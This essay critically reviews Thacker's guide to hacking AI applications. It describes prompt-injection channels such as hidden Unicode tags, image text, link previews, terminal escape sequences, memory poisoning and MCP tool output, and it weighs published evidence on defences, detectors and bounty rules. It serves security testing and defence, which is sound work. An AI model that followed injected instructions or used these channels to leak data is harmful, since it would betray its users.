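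Several entries cover text that people don't notice. An image can contain instructions that are too faint for people to see but that a model can read. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes "tag" characters that most programs don't display but models can read. A stranger's email could use them to hide commands while the user sees only an ordinary invoice. Lynch and Harang hid commands this way in a rules file for the coding editor Cursor, where the visible text only asked for secure code. Models can also write these characters, so an attacker can use them to hide stolen data inside a link. Attacks can also be spoken, as when someone talking to an AI sales caller persuades it to save false data.

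Another entry covers internal documents in a retrieval index, such as the shop's price list. The tester just asks for them. If the documents have to stay in the index, the application needs to check permissions during retrieval.

Link previews add a fourth leak to the email assistant if people use it through a chat application, and the fixes for the other three leaks would not close it. Many chat applications fetch every linked page to show a preview, so a link leaks its data immediately, without a click. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explains that Slack does this by default and that developers can turn previews off in the messages their application posts. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found the same problem in the default Telegram setup of OpenClaw, a popular agent.

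Actions chained after browsing are harder to deal with. The assistant might open a web page containing an instruction to use another tool, such as email. Thacker suggests preventing the assistant from taking further actions after it browses. That would work, but it would also block the earlier request about the accountant, where the assistant reads her checklist online and then sends her a message.

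The last entry concerns terminals, the text windows in which developers run commands. A terminal treats certain sequences of characters as instructions to change a colour, move the cursor or write to the clipboard. If an AI tool prints a model's output unchanged, an attacker may be able to trigger these instructions by getting such sequences into the output. The entry closely matches Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a 2024 post in which Rehberger had a small demonstration program summarise a malicious web page, and the output cleared the screen and made the terminal beep. Rehberger also showed that macOS Terminal could leak data through DNS lookups, a weakness that David Leadbeater had presented at a conference the year before.

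A full attack of this kind appeared in 2026, and PentesterLab (2026) summarised it in July. Instructions in a spreadsheet caused an AI command-line tool to print a control sequence, which macOS Terminal turned into a DNS request containing stolen data. The model called no tool and ran no command, so a developer who monitored only tool calls would have missed the attack. This confirms that the guide was right to list the flaw, though the attack relied on terminal behaviour that researchers had known about for three years.

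Terminal no longer behaves that way, but developers shouldn't rely on terminals being safe. In November, *iTerm2 Arbitrary Command Execution via Kitty Image Protocol APC Response Injection* (ii4gsp, 2026) described a bug in another Mac terminal, where displaying a crafted file could run commands. The bug didn't involve AI, and version 3.7.9 fixes it. Rehberger's remedy, which Thacker also recommends, is for the AI tool to convert control characters into visible text before printing them, which protects against this whole class of attacks.

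### What the method leaves out

Thacker doesn't mention persistent memory, which lets an assistant keep notes from one conversation to the next. Lynch and Harang list it as both an input and an output in their map of an agent's connections. Suppose the stranger uses the email to tell the assistant to remember to send every future summary to a certain address. Nothing leaks that day, but the note remains even if the user deletes the email. Someone who tests one conversation at a time would find nothing wrong. The closest case in the guide is text that one user plants in a shared object for another user's assistant to read.

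The guide also leaves out shared tool protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect applications to tools written by other people. The tools' descriptions and results both enter the context, so a tool's author can add text that the model reads. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025), published two months after the guide, gives an example. A tool returned a harmless description of the user's computers, plus an instruction to the model, in white text on a white background, about where to download software. Someone reading the result in a terminal wouldn't see the instruction. The guide covers hidden text and control characters, but its first step lists websites, images, emails and retrieved documents as places to test, so testers might not think to suspect the tools.

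Thacker also gives no way to prioritise the paths between the sources and sinks he lists. In a simple application, the tester can try every source with every sink, but Lynch and Harang point out that the number of possible paths grows exponentially once an agent can repeat steps, using each result to decide on the next. Their rule is "once tainted, always untrusted", so the tester follows outside text through every later step and concentrates on the sensitive actions it can reach.

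The guide also gives no success rates and no rule for how often to repeat a test. Models are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. Thacker mentions this once, when he advises hunters to include screenshots and videos in their reports. Those help to prove that an attack worked, but they don't help a tester judge whether a failed attack would work on another attempt. Suppose a malicious email works one time in twenty. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

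This is a minor problem for a bounty hunter, who needs only one success, but a much more serious one for a developer checking a fix, because a few attacks may fail only by luck. The Claude Code evaluation that Willison reported used a set of 72 indirect injection tests, which at least lets a developer count the results. Fixes can also stop working. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes a DNS leak that returned after Anthropic closed it. Thacker tells hunters to watch applications for changes and considers continual testing the most important defence, but he leaves them to decide how much testing is enough.

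## The guide's defences and its use by practitioners

Thacker lists eleven mitigations that reduce the risk of prompt injection, but he offers no guaranteed fix. He believes the list is the most comprehensive of its kind on the internet. The entries are in no obvious order of strength, and two of the weakest come first. The table groups them by what they rely on.

| Relies on | Mitigations | Thacker's own view |
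|---|---|---|
| The model's obedience | Changes to the system prompt; choosing a resistant model | Prompt changes help but can fail; for critical applications a resistant model "may be the best option" |
| Detection | Replacing known malicious strings; filtering input; purpose-built detection models; monitoring for policy violations; smoothing images or audio | String replacement is "probably one of the least effective"; detection models vary a lot in quality; smoothing is "tough" |
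| Limits on the application | User-level permissions and sandboxing; constraints on chained actions | Both are "low hanging fruit" |
| Continual testing | Security testing; safety testing | "the most important mitigation of all" |

Policy monitoring could go in two rows. Thacker describes a rule-based system that monitors input and output, which is detection, but one of his examples is preventing unauthorised tool calls. If ordinary code blocks those calls regardless of what the model outputs, the monitor is a limit on the application.

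### Relying on the model

Thacker compares adjusting the system prompt to whack-a-mole. He says that telling a model never to reveal its instructions makes them harder to extract but doesn't always work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two more careful versions of this idea. One uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. Attacks from a fixed set of known ones had success rates as low as 1%. An adaptive attack, which revises its wording in response to earlier failures, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

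They found a similar gap for most of the 12 defences they tested, several of which involved specially training the model. Their attacks used a lot of computing power and feedback, so the results show what a determined attacker can achieve and don't measure how often an ordinary malicious email works. Both figures are compatible with Thacker's modest claim that prompt changes help.

The evidence for choosing a resistant model is stronger. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at least one attack on Opus succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

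Newer models resist prompt injection better, but attackers have also improved. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues) tested seven models on 100 simulated tasks, such as booking a tutoring session. The result of the last tool call contained the attacker's text, and the attack succeeded if the model then made a particular unrelated call, such as logging someone's blood pressure. Sixteen attacking AI agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each task.

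Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 of the 100 tasks, while the older Gemini 3.6 Flash and three open-weight models each resisted in only one. Choosing a better model can greatly improve a developer's security, but a persistent attacker would still succeed in about a third of the tasks. The Google DeepMind researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so a finished product might do better.

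The attacker's strength also mattered. Within 150 attempts per task, weaker Gemini models had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon, but a second copy of Argon succeeded on 13 of the tasks. The perfect score that Willison reported for three Claude models in August is therefore evidence of safety only against attackers no stronger than those in that test.

### The claim about Gray Swan's models

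The guide's example of a resistant model is Cygnet, from the security company Gray Swan. Thacker concedes that Cygnet models refuse more requests, but says some of the company's models "have NEVER been jailbroken".

Testers had already jailbroken at least one Cygnet model when he wrote that. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers held conversations with the model, spending up to 30 minutes on each attempt. They obtained harmful answers for 70.4% of 240 test behaviours, although Cygnet's developers had reported that every automated attack they tried failed. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an automated attack that succeeded 5% of the time in one set-up and at least 67% of the time in another.

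Thacker may have meant other models, but he doesn't name them, so nobody can check the statement. Even if true, it would only weakly support his recommendation of Cygnet for applications that absolutely must not be prompt injected, because resistance to jailbreaks doesn't guarantee resistance to injection.

The guide also advertises a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), contestants broke all 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The contest didn't test the claim about Cygnet, because all the models came from other developers.

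### Detection

Thacker expected a company to eventually sell a fast and accurate prompt injection detector. Google's Model Armor, a commercial filter, is close to what he described, but Nasr and colleagues got past it and two other detectors more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

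Detectors are more useful against attackers who don't adapt. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 7.5% with either of two detection-based defences. One defence kept the agent's utility, its ability to complete its ordinary tasks, at 90%, while the other cut it to 40%. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors worth having as one layer among several, since they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

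Those experiments used text, so they don't show whether Thacker's idea of smoothing images or audio to destroy hidden instructions would work. He presents it as room for innovation, not as a proven defence.

### Limits on the application

User-level permissions would have stopped the cross-user leak that Brandel found, but they don't protect users from a malicious email in their own inbox.

To guard against chained actions, Thacker suggests restricting multi-step actions, requiring confirmation before one response triggers another action, and limiting the number of tools in a single turn. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is stricter, requiring that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. A cap on tool calls doesn't meet this standard, since one outgoing email is enough to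 leak a login code.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, comes much closer. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to find out what the accountant needs and reply to her. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to find her emails, extract the list of documents and send a reply. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts the list. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against a policy. A stranger's email might corrupt the list, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox.

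*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with similar designs. It cites the CaMeL developers' result on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens.

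Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but suggest a greater loss of utility. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL let through only 2.5% of attacks, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but its utility was just 27.5%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports a large loss of utility when CaMeL's policy checks were on, although they blocked every attack. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Separating the two models therefore isn't enough, and much of the protection comes from the policy checks.

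Designs of this kind can't secure some requests. If the user tells the assistant to follow the instructions in an accountant's email, the instructions are supposed to come from outside, and code that tracks the origin of data can't tell a real request from a forged one. It also can't stop a web page from distorting a product recommendation, a case close to the exception Thacker made in his November revision.

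Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested these designs mostly against fixed sets of attacks. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had earned their good scores in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. Progent reduced the attacks' average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%. The result is encouraging but limited, because they used one small model and one attack template. Still, an attacker who fools the model also has to get past the rules, which better wording alone doesn't change.

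On current evidence, Thacker's two "low hanging fruit" entries belong at the top of his list. In his November post, he moves closer to this ranking by asking developers to focus on "the architecture of the application" rather than on rules they hope the model follows.

### Testing

Testing doesn't stop attacks by itself, but the right tests show developers which of their other measures work. *The Devil is in the Context* first tested a selection of existing attacks, and none succeeded, even against the undefended agent. A developer who relied on those attacks would have missed the weakness that the paper's new attacks exposed.

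Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker's success rate rose with repeated attempts, from 4.7% with one to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Thacker recommends penetration tests by people, followed by a bug bounty programme. This was sound advice in 2025. Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with an automated search on a set of scenarios. The human testers collectively broke all of them, while the search broke 69%.

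People may have lost that lead since. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected from human contestants work less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, while the researchers' own agents succeeded on a third of the tasks against Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is rough, because the contestants wrote their attacks for other models and pursued harmful goals, which a model can recognise more easily.

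Large developers have adopted something like continual testing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's indirect injection contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, in partnership with government institutes and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Commercial ties

Thacker had financial or advisory ties to several of the companies he recommends. In the newsletter that launched the guide, he marked the items on Gray Swan and Haize Labs as sponsored and called Haize Labs "my Q1 sponsor". The guide's list of mitigations recommends Gray Swan's models and contest, and names Haize Labs for safety testing, without mentioning the sponsorship.

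The list also names SPLX for safety testing. On his website, Thacker says he was an advisor to SPLX, which another company has since acquired, and that he sits on HackerOne's Hacker Advisory Board. He gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he held either role when he wrote the guide. HackerOne is one of three bounty platforms he suggests, and he invites readers to hire him for a penetration test.

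The independent evidence for testing is strong enough that Thacker's interest in selling it hardly matters. The guide's claim about Gray Swan is more troubling because it is an unsourced claim about a sponsor's product, and published results had already contradicted it for at least one model.

### Reception

The guide quickly reached a professional audience. Clint Gibler put it in the headline of issue 269 of his security newsletter, tl;dr sec, *New AI Security Tools, Ransomware in AWS, How to Hack AI Apps*. He called the guide a "nicely detailed post by my friend Joseph Thacker" and praised its responsibility model, vulnerability lists and mitigations.

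Thacker also offered a three-hour masterclass on the material, with live questions and some practical hacking, then turned the guide into a three-part series on *Vulnus ex Machina* (2025), the podcast he co-hosts. The first episode, in April, covered reconnaissance. The second, in May, covered prompt injection, traditional vulnerabilities and AI-specific features. In the third, in June, he presented AI bugs he had found and how much he was paid for them. Another podcast that interviewed him listed the guide among its resources.

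Most of the recommendations for the guide came from Thacker himself, a friend or an interviewer. None of this evidence shows that a reader found or fixed a bug because of the guide. The bugs in the June episode are better evidence that Thacker is good at this work than that others can learn his method from the guide.

Another guide for beginners suggests that Thacker's approach is at least not unique to him. *AI Hacking 101* (Hall and Takahashi, 2026), written for 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, tells hunters to map an application's inputs and outputs and look for a path from text an attacker controls to a harmful action. This is close to Thacker's sources and sinks. The resemblance may come from a shared source, since *AI Hacking 101* doesn't cite Thacker's guide but does cite Rehberger, whose blog Thacker calls the best single resource on the subject.

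The automated hacking agent of 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Thacker and JD, his partner on the project, say that 88 of its 126 findings were rated high or critical. But the findings they describe in detail are mostly conventional web flaws, such as a customer database that required no login, rather than flaws in AI applications.

### Reporting a bug, and what programmes pay for

Thacker says programmes dismiss many AI findings because the harm is unclear, so he advises hunters to explain in their reports what an attacker could do or steal. He also advises them to work out whether the model provider or the application's developer can fix the problem, report it to that party, and include screenshots and videos.

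Nine months later, Thacker added that bug bounty hunters should name the specific flaw in a report's title, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", and not just prompt injection. He and his friends had lost money when their reports were wrongly marked as duplicates.

Merging the reports of three leaks from nearly the same email could leave two of the leaks open. A manager could argue that the three are one problem and that a good enough filter would stop them all, but the results for filters suggest this is unlikely to work.

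Hall and Takahashi recommend a similar title, which names the technique and the boundary the attacker crossed. They consider the explanation of why the attack works the most important part of a report. That explanation would also help with duplicates, since the manager can see from it which part of the application failed.

Current bounty rules are largely consistent with Thacker's view of impact. Google bases the rewards in its AI programme on the harm done and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data.

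OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* explicitly covers prompt injection, but only when a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that the problem must have clear steps to fix it. Jailbreaks are out of scope, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for them. Thacker described much the same approach in 2025. His advice about choosing the right recipient for a report matters less here, because OpenAI both trains the model and builds the product, and its staff may move reports between the safety and security programmes.

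OpenAI requires stronger evidence than Thacker does. An injection must work at least 50% of the time, so a hunter needs to repeat the attack and record how often it fails, rather than submit a video of one success. The threshold also excludes some real dangers. An email that works 5% of the time wouldn't qualify, but an attacker who sent it to a thousand users of the same assistant could expect about fifty successes.
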